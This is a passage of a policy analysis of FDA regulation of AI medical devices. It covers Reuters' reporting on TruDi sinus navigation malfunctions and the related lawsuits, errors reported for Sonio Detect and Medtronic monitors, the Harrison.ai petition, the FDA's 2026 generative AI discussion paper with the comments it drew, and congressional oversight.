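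To compare the risk to patients before and after the launch, a researcher would need the number of operations, which the FDA's database does not record. For a hypothetical example, if surgeons used TruDi in 2,000 operations before the launch and 25,000 after it, the published counts would mean 4 reports per 1,000 operations in both periods. If they used it in only 4,000 operations after the launch, the same counts would mean a later rate of 25 per 1,000, about six times the earlier rate.

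Wider use could explain the whole rise only if surgeons had used TruDi about eleven times as often per year as in the early period. That would be a large increase, but the early period began before any hospital owned the system and included the months of 2020 when hospitals postponed much elective surgery.

The proportion of reports describing an injury hardly changed. One of the eight early reports described an injury, and about one in ten of the later ones appear to have done so. If the AI had introduced a more dangerous kind of failure, the proportion might have risen. This is weak evidence because only one early report described an injury, but it fits wider use or more diligent reporting at least as well as a new danger.

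### Other explanations for the rise

TruDi changed in other ways around the same time. The version the FDA cleared in January 2020 extended the system to operations at the base of the skull, where a small error can do more damage. The company also kept adding instruments, each of which can malfunction.

On 12 November 2021, six weeks after the AI launch, Acclarent began recalling 1,543 wrongly calibrated TruDi suction instruments, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021). The system might not show their position accurately enough. If the surgeon didn't notice, this could cause harms such as damage to the carotid artery or optic nerve, or a leak of cerebrospinal fluid. Similar harms appear in the later injury reports.

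The lot numbers of these instruments seem to begin with the year and month of manufacture. If so, the company made them between March 2019 and July 2021, before it launched the AI. Surgeons may therefore have had the same problem earlier without reporting it. Once a recall notice describes a fault, a surgeon who had blamed the patient's position or a hurried setup may recognize it and complain.

Companies can also ask for complaints directly in recall notices. When Acclarent recalled TruDi software in 2023 because it displayed a curette in the wrong place, the company asked hospitals to phone in any adverse reactions or quality problems, according to the FDA's record. Lawsuits can also lead to reports, because a company that learns of a serious injury from a court filing may have to report it long after the operation. TruDi also changed owners in 2024, and a new owner may judge differently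 which malfunctions it has to report.

Duplicate reports are a less convincing explanation for the rise. There were probably fewer than 100 separate events, but duplicates could have inflated the early count too, so they explain the rise only if they became much more common.

Navigation can also be inaccurate when nothing has broken. UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024) measured the accuracy of TruDi version 2.3 using images that surgeons recorded during routine operations. Citardi, the surgeon who led the research, said the patient should ideally be matched to the scan to within 1 mm. In practice, navigation errors seem to exceed 1.5 mm, and some surgeons report errors of more than 3 mm. TruDi's specification is 2 mm. A surgeon who noticed a 3 mm error could reasonably report it, whether or not the AI was running.

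Balloon sinuplasty, the operation in both lawsuits, widens the opening of a sinus with a small balloon. ENTtoday's *What are the adverse events related to balloon sinuplasty (BSP)?* (2020) summarizes a study of 208 reports to the FDA from 2008 to the end of 2018, years before TruDi had AI. Leaks of cerebrospinal fluid were already among the most common events, so the injuries themselves don't indicate that AI was involved either.

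### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Reuters divided the reports by date. The article does not show how many of the later reports involved a system with the two AI features, TruSeg and TruPath, installed and switched on. That information would be more useful than the date because it would allow a comparison between operations with and without AI.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
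|---|---|
| Wider use | The number of operations grew about as fast as the number of reports |
| Changed reporting habits | Reports jumped after a recall notice or lawsuit, or also rose for competing systems |
| Duplicates | Many reports share the same date, hospital and injury |
| Faulty instruments | Reports cluster around the recalled suction instruments |
| Ordinary software faults | Reports begin with a particular version and occur even when the AI is off |
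| AI features | Reports are more frequent per operation with the AI on, and saved scans show wrong labels or paths |

Competing navigation systems would make a good comparison group, and the FDA's page for TruDi's product code lists ones from Brainlab, ClaroNav, Fiagon and Medtronic. DeviceClearance's *TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*, an unofficial page, counts 1,199 malfunction reports for all devices under that code. If Reuters' figure is close to complete, TruDi would account for less than a tenth of them. But Reuters found injury reports for TruDi and the page lists none, so the page's count is probably incomplete. The page also doesn't give the number of operations, and TruDi's small share of the reports would be reassuring only if its share of the operations were larger.

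The best evidence about the injuries would come from the patients' scans. Independent surgeons could run each scan through the software version the hospital used at the time and mark any wrong label or unsafe path. They should do the same with scans from operations that went well, without knowing which were which. If the labels were equally good in both groups, the AI would be an unlikely cause of most of the injuries.

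Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connected TruDi or its AI to any alleged injury. Integra is right that an adverse event report does not establish a cause, but its argument is much stronger for the AI than for the system as a whole. Most of the injury reports specifically allege that the system showed surgeons the wrong position, and Acclarent's own recall notices warned that position errors could injure patients. The notices do not prove that an error caused any particular injury, but they make the possibility hard to dismiss.

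### Erin Ralph's case

On 23 June 2022, the surgeon Marc Dean performed a balloon sinuplasty on Erin Ralph at a hospital in Fort Worth, Texas. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026) takes the date from a court filing. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean, and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot. After she left the hospital, it emerged that she had had a stroke, and she returned for five days in intensive care. According to an online fundraising appeal, surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. More than a year later, she said in an interview that she was still in therapy and found it hard to walk without a brace.

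Before suing, Ralph asked a Texas court on 15 August 2023 for permission to collect evidence, according to Bishop in *AI Litigation Update*. Rule 202 of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure allows this to investigate a possible claim, but only if the likely benefit outweighs the burden on the other side. Ralph wanted internal documents from Acclarent and sworn testimony from a company representative.

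*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024) set out the possible causes that Ralph wanted to investigate: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, and a defect in the navigation device, particularly in its use of AI. Ralph already had a sworn statement from Dean and testimony from the monitoring company, but her lawyer said this evidence was inconclusive. The monitoring seemed to have worked properly, and Dean's records showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

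Such a record would fit a tracking error, a labeling error or a surgeon's misjudgment of a correct display. If TruSeg was running and both the tracking and the artery's label were correct, its proximity alert should have sounded. The public record does not show whether it did, which would be important evidence.

### The Texas ruling of 2024

The trial judge granted Ralph's request on 29 April 2024. On 7 June, the Court of Appeals in Fort Worth ordered the judge to reverse that decision. Justice Brian Walker wrote that Ralph's petition mostly repeated the wording of Rule 202 and did not explain why she needed the testimony before suing. Ralph's lawyer had argued that a lawsuit would be expensive and that the deadline for filing one was 21 June. He also feared that Acclarent would move the case to federal court and argue that federal law overrode her claim. The appeals court found these reasons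 insufficient.

The court also thought Ralph already had enough information to sue. Her lawyer had told the trial judge about complaints, made since the AI launch, that surgeons were ending up in the wrong parts of the sinuses, and about a voluntary recall with little explanation. He did not identify the recall, but by then Acclarent had recalled both the suction instruments and the software that misplaced the curette. The public records for those recalls give reasons, and neither mentions AI.

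Acclarent had offered Ralph's lawyer a sworn statement naming the supplier of the AI and stating whether the FDA had approved its inclusion. The lawyer wanted a deposition instead, arguing that only a deposition would ensure complete and accurate answers. Acclarent was therefore prepared to answer the question that TruDi's public FDA files leave open, but the court's opinion does not contain the answer. The references to a supplier suggest that an outside company developed at least part of the AI.

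Yeary (2024), writing on a blog about drug and device litigation, approved of the ruling and argued that plaintiffs should sue before they see a company's files. This is a reasonable way to protect companies from speculative demands, and Ralph could still seek the same evidence after suing. But suing is an expensive way to find out whether the FDA reviewed a feature of a surgical device. The FDA could answer that question for every patient if its public summaries recorded when a device gained AI.

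The ruling concerned only the evidence Ralph could collect before suing. The court did not decide whether TruDi was defective or whether its AI contributed to her injury. Bishop expected other courts to follow the trial judge in allowing questions about AI before a lawsuit, but that seems optimistic because the appeals court had overturned the judge's decision.

Ralph then sued Acclarent and other defendants in Dallas County. Dean is not a defendant, but in January 2025 Ralph asked the court to make him provide evidence as an outside witness.

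### Donna Fernihough's case

Dean was also the surgeon in the other case. He performed a balloon sinuplasty on Donna Fernihough on 19 May 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026). Fernihough alleges that one of her carotid arteries "blew" during the operation and that blood sprayed onto an Acclarent representative who was watching. She had a stroke the same day, according to her suit against Acclarent and several manufacturers in federal court in Fort Worth. If a representative was there, Acclarent learned of the injury immediately and could have preserved the system's data.

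Fernihough makes more detailed claims than Ralph about how TruDi came to include AI. She alleges that Jeff Hopkins, then Acclarent's president, wanted to add it "as a marketing tool" so that the company could advertise new technology. When Acclarent officials approached Dean about the plan, he allegedly warned them of problems they needed to resolve first. Fernihough claims that Acclarent lowered its safety standards to get the technology to market quickly and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it.

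Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning. A court order keeps the material supporting Fernihough's claims confidential, and Hopkins did not respond to the reporters. Dean's lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

How concerning the 80% goal is depends on what Acclarent measured. If it was the share of structures that TruSeg labels correctly, the company was willing to accept one wrong label in five, which would be very poor for a system that guides instruments near the brain. But developers often test this kind of software by measuring how much its outline of a structure overlaps with an expert's. If the software drew a round artery 5 mm wide about 0.8 mm too far to one side, the overlap would be about 80%. That error is smaller than the 2 mm that TruDi's specification allows for tracking. The allegation also concerns a goal, and the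 finished software may have done better or worse.

Dean began consulting for Acclarent in 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, according to a federal database of payments to doctors. At least $135,000 of this related to TruDi. Integra told Reuters that he is no longer a TruDi consultant and that its payments to him since it bought Acclarent were for meals. The fees make it plausible that Acclarent asked for his opinion before the launch, but they do not show what he told the company. They could also give either side a reason to question his testimony.

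### What the plaintiffs would have to show

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Even if a jury accepted that TruDi misled Dean, the plaintiffs would still need evidence that the AI was responsible.

Ralph's lawyer described the AI as the part that shows a surgeon where he is in the sinus. That does not match Acclarent's description, in which a magnetic sensor tracks the instrument and the AI works on the scan. To blame the AI, the plaintiffs could try to prove that it mislabeled the artery or drew an unsafe path. They could also argue that the update that added AI disrupted the tracking, which would put the update at fault even if the trained model worked as intended.

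One of the suits alleges that TruDi was "arguably safer" before the company added AI. A jury might accept this claim without learning why the system became less safe. But the same surgeon performed the same kind of operation in both cases, and may have used the same equipment, so the cases are not independent evidence. TruDi's two known recalls do not offer an obvious alternative explanation, because they involved suction instruments and curettes, while Ralph's petition concerned a balloon device.

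Both operations took place after the AI launch and before the FDA cleared version 3 in July 2023. If the AI features were in use, the surgeon may have been relying on software that the FDA had never reviewed.

Both suits were ongoing when Reuters published its article. The AI Incident Database's entry on Fernihough's case, created in June 2026, mentions no verdict or settlement. The status of both cases in late 2026 is uncertain.

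### Sonio Detect

The other two products Reuters described in detail are better examples of possible AI errors, because the reports concern tasks the AI itself performs.

Sonio Detect identifies fetal structures in ultrasound images. Someone reported to the FDA that its algorithm was faulty and associated the structures with "the wrong body parts". The report does not mention harm to any patient. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that the FDA had not asked Sonio to do anything. The health department did not answer Reuters' questions about it.

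Reuters dates the report to June 2025 in the text of the article but to June 2022 beneath a highlighted quotation. A Vietnamese newspaper's copy of the article, published on 10 February, has the same inconsistency. June 2025 is much more likely, because the FDA did not clear the first version of the software until 25 July 2023, according to Innolitics' *Sonio Detect* (2023). The original report in the FDA's database would show which date is correct.

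Some wrong labels are to be expected even when the software works as well as it did in testing, and it can be wrong about one time in seven for the hardest structures. Innolitics' *Sonio Detect* (2024) gives the results for the version that the FDA cleared in April 2024, which the company tested on 36,769 images. Depending on the structure and the stage of pregnancy, the software detected 86.1% to 96.7% of the structures that were present and reported 85.6% to 97.6% of absent structures as absent.

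The person who filed the report may have seen ordinary mistakes of this kind, or a fault that made the software repeatedly confuse the same two structures. A fault like that would be more serious, but one short report is not enough to tell which it was. The software is meant to assist someone examining the same images, so the user has a chance to catch an error. Users are less likely to do so if they come to trust the labels.

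The FDA cleared version 3 on 16 March 2026, five weeks after the article, according to Innolitics' *Sonio Detect (v3)* (2026). The application number indicates that Sonio applied in 2025, before Reuters published. The clearance does not show whether the reviewers knew of the complaint or whether the new version fixed the problem.

### Medtronic's heart monitors

Reuters also found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's LINQ monitors had failed to recognize abnormal heart rhythms or pauses. These monitors are implanted under the skin and record the heartbeat over a long period. Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI is meant to reduce false alerts, which can take up a clinic's time and distract staff from real ones. But Medtronic acknowledges in its product literature that the algorithm may mistake a real event for a false one.

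None of the 16 reports mentioned an injury. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all of them and found only one abnormal rhythm that the device had missed. It attributed some of the other incidents to data display problems, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of them. It declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

If Medtronic is right, 15 of the 16 reports did not describe a missed rhythm, so simply counting reports can be very misleading. But the company has an interest in this conclusion, and outsiders cannot check it without the recordings. The count of 16 may also be too low, because a missed rhythm, like a missed nodule, can easily go unreported.

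A display fault can matter as much as a wrong prediction, because a doctor who cannot see a recorded pause is no better off than one whose monitor failed to detect it. Distinguishing between the two faults is mainly useful for deciding what to fix.

Reuters therefore found possible AI errors with no known injury, and injuries with no confirmed AI error. None of its examples combines the two.

### Errors and later coverage

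Apart from the date of the Sonio report, the article contains a mistake about recalls. Reuters said the share of AI device recalls that came within a year of authorization was about twice the recall rate of comparable devices. The study behind this claim compared how early the recalls came, not how common they were.

Reuters called the reports about TruDi unconfirmed, explained that the FDA does not intend such reports to determine causes, and said the role of AI was unclear. Some later coverage left out these caveats. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*, presents the increase from eight to 100 reported incidents as a rise in incidents caused by the AI. The article also says Reuters' examples came from lawsuits over three AI devices, but Reuters described lawsuits only about TruDi and took the other two examples from reports to the FDA.

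The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, has separate entries for Ralph and Fernihough. Both entries describe the claims as allegations and rely mainly on the Reuters article, so they do not independently confirm it. They also list Acclarent as a developer of the AI, which the company disputes.

### The connection to the FDA's staff losses

The cuts to the FDA's AI staff could not have led to the injuries in the two lawsuits, though a reader could easily conclude that they did because the article presents the two together. Acclarent launched TruDi's AI in 2021, and the operations took place in 2022 and 2023, when the FDA was still expanding its AI team. Before the cuts, the FDA had also cleared the version of Sonio Detect that was on sale in June 2025.

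If Acclarent added the AI without a new submission, even a fully staffed FDA would have had nothing to review before the launch. More staff might have helped later, by asking why reports about TruDi were increasing. Reuters does not report whether anyone at the FDA noticed the increase, and the health department's spokesperson said the agency does not discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters.

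The former employees warned that reviewers are now more likely to miss things, a concern that applies to devices the FDA has reviewed since early 2025. To test this, researchers would have to follow those devices for several years and compare their faults with those of similar products the FDA cleared before the cuts.

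## What the FDA did in 2026

The Department of Health and Human Services, responding to Reuters on the FDA's behalf, said the agency applied equal standards and was still recruiting, but declined to discuss compliance matters. Its spokesperson, Andrew Nixon, called patient safety the agency's "highest priority" and said the agency saw "tremendous promise" in digital health.

The reply, as Reuters printed it, does not dispute the staff losses that current and former employees described. It also does not give the number of recruits or a date by which the FDA expects to replace the people it lost.

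It is unclear whether the FDA has acted on TruDi since the article. A lack of public announcements would be weak evidence that it has not, because the agency can ask a company for records or inspect a factory without telling the public.

The FDA's main policy decisions on AI devices in 2026 do not seem to have been responses to the article either. It issued new guidance in January, before the article, and ruled on a company's petition in April. In August it published a discussion paper that followed advisory committee meetings in November 2024 and November 2025, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

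### Looser rules for wellness products and decision support

In its January guidance, the FDA relaxed its oversight of wellness products and clinical decision support software, both of which are at the edge of its authority. A product that falls outside the legal definition of a device needs no clearance, and its maker does not have to report adverse events to the FDA.

Companies already sell some AI features without FDA review. In 2024, the diabetes company Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personal wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no submission to the FDA, according to MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told the outlet that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said the FDA had loosened some limits on what counts as a wellness tool but had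 not changed how it regulates software that is a medical device.

The guidance should reduce the FDA's work, because companies will file fewer applications for products near the boundary of what it regulates. It probably won't do much to reduce the workload of the reviewers who most need AI specialists, because software that analyzes medical images still needs review. The agency will also hear less about faults in the products it no longer oversees.

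### The Harrison.ai petition

In April, the FDA had a chance to reduce its work much more. Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, had asked it to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The types were software that helps diagnose lesions suspicious for cancer, software that both detects and diagnoses disease, triage software that flags urgent scans, and medical image analyzers. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) review in 2025, according to Carey, though not all of them belonged to these types.

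Harrison.ai argued in its petition that a company with a clearance for one such product had shown it could develop others. That company would assess the risk of each new product itself and plan monitoring after sale in proportion to that risk. Harrison.ai also argued that radiologists would readily notice harmful changes in the software by looking at the images or through routine testing. The proposal had some appeal for an understaffed agency because reviewers could have spent more time on unfamiliar products.

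The FDA refused on 1 April in a 16-page letter. It reasoned that a clearance shows only that one product is equivalent to one predicate, not that the company holding the clearance is skilled in developing such software or "even has experience with" it. TruDi is an example, since Integra acquired the system after the FDA had cleared all three versions.

Skill with one type of software may not carry over to another either. A detection program finds suspicious spots, while some diagnostic programs score a spot the radiologist has already marked. They need different tests, and often different data and a different way to establish the right answer.

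The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would notice errors. Without a biopsy, a doctor often cannot tell whether the software has flagged a cancer or a harmless spot on a screening mammogram. A radiologist looking at the same image may therefore have no way to know that the software has become less accurate. This was the FDA's most persuasive reason, and it is consistent with research showing that adverse event reports seldom reveal wrong predictions.

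The petition also gave the FDA no way to evaluate each company's monitoring plan. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The FDA's objections are weaker against a narrower exemption, such as one for a company making modest changes to its own cleared product. For such cases, the agency recommended predetermined change control plans. It also invited companies to seek its advice before they apply.

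The decision did not change the FDA's workload, apart from any extra advice meetings. It also required a smaller staff to review every new product of these types.

### A discussion paper instead of guidance

The FDA changed commissioners in May, and by August Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner, but Michelle Tarver still ran the device center. On 18 August, the agency released its discussion paper on generative AI and linked it to the Trump administration's aim of using AI to bring innovative medical products to market faster.

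The Digital Health Center of Excellence led the work under Rick Abramson, by then its director. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Many companies had expected draft guidance, which would have given them more information about what to prepare.

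Generative AI is hard to review because its inputs and outputs are open-ended. Unlike a program that only marks nodules on scans, a chatbot that advises patients about symptoms may receive almost any question and may answer the same question differently on different days. Many companies also build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company supplies and can update.

The FDA has little experience with such devices, and the health department says the agency has yet to authorize one. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites a possible exception, a product from the company UpDoc that the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025. The product uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, which may be why the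 department does not count it.

### Grading the risk

The paper suggests placing each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information, such as a heart disease risk score, to giving advice that pushes the user toward an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output.

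Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash would rank low on this grid, while advice on adjusting a dose of long-acting insulin would rank high, even though the software only provides information in both cases. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA would judge the software by what it does in practice. A company could not lower its product's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction, and reviewers would consider how a long conversation might shift from information to advice. They would also count unnecessary alarm as a fault, because a chatbot that tells everyone to go to the emergency department does harm.

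Functions that measure something could rank higher because users often cannot check the result, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The same reasoning would apply to TruDi, whose users cannot see behind the bone. However, the paper covers only generative AI, and nothing suggests that TruDi uses it.

Covington, a law firm that advises device companies, points out that the grid does not help a company decide whether its software is a medical device, and that the paper does not specify how the grid relates to the three existing device classes or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Two reviewers could therefore agree on a product's position in the grid and still ask for very different tests.

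### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a sequence for generative AI similar to the one used in medical training. Medical students take exams and then practise under supervision, because no school can test them on every patient they may meet.

The first stage, which the paper calls benchmarking, would consist of large numbers of automated tests without patients. The paper lists ten things a company might test, depending on the product, including whether the software recognizes an emergency, admits uncertainty, calculates doses correctly for a patient's weight, and gives consistent answers when a user rephrases a question. Another is whether it works equally well for people with different accents or levels of literacy. For agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps on their own, the company might also test whether the software stops for human approval before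 doing something irreversible. The company would test the finished product, not the foundation model alone.

In the second stage, clinical confirmation, the company would check performance under more realistic conditions. The paper gives five options:

- running the software on stored data from real patients
- "shadow" use, in which the software works alongside doctors but nobody sees its outputs during care
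- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- a study that follows patients forward, which could be a randomized trial

The FDA would not require shadow use for every device, but it would show more about everyday performance than tests on stored scans, which the agency relies on to clear most radiology software.

The company would also need a standard to compare the results with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two possibilities from the paper, a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". A panel can correct one member's mistake, so a device might match the typical doctor and still fall well short of the panel. A device may also repeat the same error at every hospital that uses it, while a doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients. Both points favor the panel,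 at least for functions that could cause serious harm.

Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. Lenz argues that the paper does not address how a company should first define what a product with such varied outputs is supposed to do. Without that definition, the company has no sound basis for choosing a passing score.

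Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

Innolitics expects shared benchmarks to make scores comparable across applications, which could save reviewers time. But a published test can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well without being more capable. The FDA acknowledges this risk. It would need specialists to recognize these inflated scores and keep the tests up to date, which is the kind of work it hired its AI scientists to do.

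### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The paper's most consequential idea, which the device center is considering, is "to accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after sale.

The company could monitor the device by repeating its benchmark tests at intervals and comparing the scores with the original ones. Independent clinicians could review a sample of real inputs and outputs. The company could also watch for signs of drift, such as a change in the patients who use the device or an update to the foundation model. The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work.

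Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, has argued for such a trade since 2024. A study before sale tests one version of the software on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues as the software and its users change, and it can find failures that nobody predicted. In 2024 the consultancy proposed nightly tests, partly to detect when a supplier changes its model without notice. Its clients would save money from this trade, but the technical argument is sound because no test before launch can measure the effects of a later update.

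The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. In its TEMPO pilot, companies can collect data from real use without first obtaining the authorization normally required. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone, according to MedTech Dive.

The idea also resembles the Harrison.ai petition, which proposed replacing review with monitoring after sale. The discussion paper would keep the review and specify more of the monitoring. Whether that is enough depends on which weaknesses of the current reporting system the monitoring would fix.

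| Weakness of adverse event reports | Would the proposed monitoring help? |
|---|---|
| Nobody notices a wrong output | Partly: clinicians may find it in a sample, but not if the right answer emerges only later |
| Accuracy declines gradually | Yes, if the tests reflect current patients |
| A good average hides poor results for one group | Only if the sample includes enough people from that group |
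| Reports do not show how often doctors use the device | Yes: a random sample gives an error rate |
| The maker decides what to report | Not unless the maker must submit all its results |
| The FDA lacks staff to follow up | No: the results would give staff more to read |

The clinicians' review would be the biggest improvement, because it does not depend on a patient coming to harm and someone suspecting the software. But clinicians who review only a small sample will find rare errors slowly. Suppose a chatbot holds 50,000 conversations a month and gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000. If clinicians review 200 conversations a month, they have about an 18% chance of seeing a dangerous answer in the first month. They would take five months on average to find one, and by then the chatbot would have given about 250 dangerous answers.

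A test of 3,000 simulated conversations before launch would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one such answer, with no patient at risk. This assumes that the simulations resemble real conversations and that the graders recognize the error. Automation makes a test of this size affordable, so there is little reason to rely on monitoring to catch such errors. Monitoring is more valuable for problems that arise only in real use or after an update.

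The FDA's argument about mammograms also applies to checking a sample. Without the biopsy result, an independent clinician who reviews the same image later may do no better than the radiologist, which limits what the sample can show.

Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. The FDA can already order studies after a device goes on sale, but it is not clear that this power extends to permanent checks on every generative AI product. The agency would also have to act on bad results, and it almost never orders recalls. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates."

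Under its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, the device center can already allow some devices onto the market while questions about their effectiveness remain, if later data can answer them. In Lenz's experience, the center has been reluctant to use that option. Reviewers may have been right to hesitate, because few AI devices have a registered trial and FDA staff often skip checks on recalls.

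The trade seems reasonable for functions low on the risk grid, where a mistake does little damage before someone finds it. It is much harder to defend for insulin doses or stroke treatment unless the FDA can see the results and withdraw permission quickly. In either case, it would probably add to the agency's work over time because monitoring, unlike a review, produces new results for as long as the device is in use.

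### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comment period closed on 19 October.

Business groups accepted much of the approach but wanted to limit its legal effect. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a company needs. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, does not want a device's position on the grid to determine its class or route to market, both of which existing law already governs. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples.

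One of its concerns is that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk. A company might, for example, change "go to the emergency department" to "consider seeking care" to qualify for lighter testing, even if the weaker wording led some patients to stay at home. Requirements that rise gradually would reduce this incentive, but they would make it easier for companies to dispute where a product belongs.

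The Chamber disagrees with the FDA about how to rate the risk of software for patients. The FDA suggests in its paper that this software may deserve a higher risk rating because patients cannot easily check an answer. The Chamber would base the rating on what happens between the output and any treatment. It considers a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment safer than one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. This distinction is useful but does not remove the FDA's concern, because a patient may act on an answer before the appointment.

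The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which could imply that software has a doctor's general ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks and a clear account of where the product is unreliable.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that organizations of doctors and hospitals want the companies that make these products to be responsible for their safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

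Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working well but that "that's not always happening." Owens expects hospitals to vet the tools and use them responsibly, and was pleased that the FDA had emphasized monitoring. Making manufacturers responsible is sensible because they control the software, but they cannot measure its accuracy without hospital records. A workable rule would therefore have to require some data sharing, whoever is liable.

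In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, the trade journalist Reuter (2026) reports that patients were among those who commented. Their priorities were clearer in the more than 100 responses to the FDA's 2025 request about measuring AI in use. According to MedTech Dive, patients called for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies wanted the FDA to rely on existing rules. Medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting.

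Some patient advocates want the FDA to oversee more than medical devices. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots and AI companions need more oversight even if their makers do not market them for health. Overseeing them would greatly enlarge the FDA's task, which the January guidance reduced. But people do use general chatbots for medical advice, and the proposed tests would not cover those chatbots.

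On 3 November, two weeks after the comment period closed, Reuter wrote that the FDA still planned to develop a policy on generative AI devices. The health department had told MedTech Dive that the discussion paper would inform future guidance. The device center lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among its work for the current fiscal year.

Covington warns that a formal policy on generative AI could be months or years away. The FDA issued its final guidance on changes to AI software more than five years after its discussion paper on the subject. It authorized the first change control plans in 2020, before that guidance was final, so companies learned from individual decisions what it would accept. If the agency takes the same course with generative AI, its reviewers will have to set the standards case by case.

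## What Congress asked for and did, 2024 to 2026

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI left open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Only Congress can give the FDA new powers, and Congress also sets its taxpayer funding and authorizes the fees it collects from companies. Between 2024 and 2026, Congress and its auditors asked the FDA more than once which powers it lacks over AI devices, but the agency does not seem to have given a specific answer in public.

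### No known response to Reuters

No member of Congress appears to have cited the Reuters investigation in a letter, hearing, statement or bill. Congressional staff may have raised it with the FDA privately.

Some documents from 2026 concern the FDA but were not responses to the Reuters article. Eight days after the article, the chair of the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee published *Patients and Families First*, a report on reforming the FDA that mentions neither Reuters nor TruDi. In May, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) wrote to the FDA about the cybersecurity of medical devices made in China. In July, Representative Frank Pallone (2026) cited a Reuters story in a letter about the FDA's staff cuts, but that story dated from April 2025 and concerned the dismissal of officials who negotiate drug fees.

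The House Appropriations Committee came a little closer in a report of 1 May 2026, which expressed concern that companies had knowingly withheld research showing harm from their drugs or devices and asked the FDA for a briefing on its investigations. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues could not tell what had prompted the concern (*Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). The Reuters article is a poor match because the allegation about TruDi is that Acclarent ignored a warning, not that it hid research.

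Press reports have led to action before. Senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to study device recalls after ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* investigated Philips breathing machines. But the Philips recall involved far more patients than the TruDi reports, and the company had already conceded that the machines needed correcting.

Congress was also paying little attention to the FDA in general. Roll Call's *Top-down approach has Congress AWOL on FDA, experts say*, published a month before the Reuters article, reported that Commissioner Marty Makary had appeared before Congress only once since his confirmation in March 2025, for a routine budget hearing. Joshua Sharfstein, a senior FDA official under President Obama, said that cuts on the same scale in his time would have led to a hearing "very quickly". The health department replied that Makary was engaging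 with Congress as the law requires.

### GAO's recommendation on legal powers

The oldest open request to the FDA dates from 25 January 2024. GAO's *Federal Regulation* (2024) examined how several agencies were coping with new technologies, including drones and AI devices. FDA officials told the auditors that updated powers would help them regulate AI devices, but the agency had not clearly told Congress which parts of the law it wanted to change. GAO recommended that the FDA identify the specific changes, document them and send them to Congress, and the FDA agreed.

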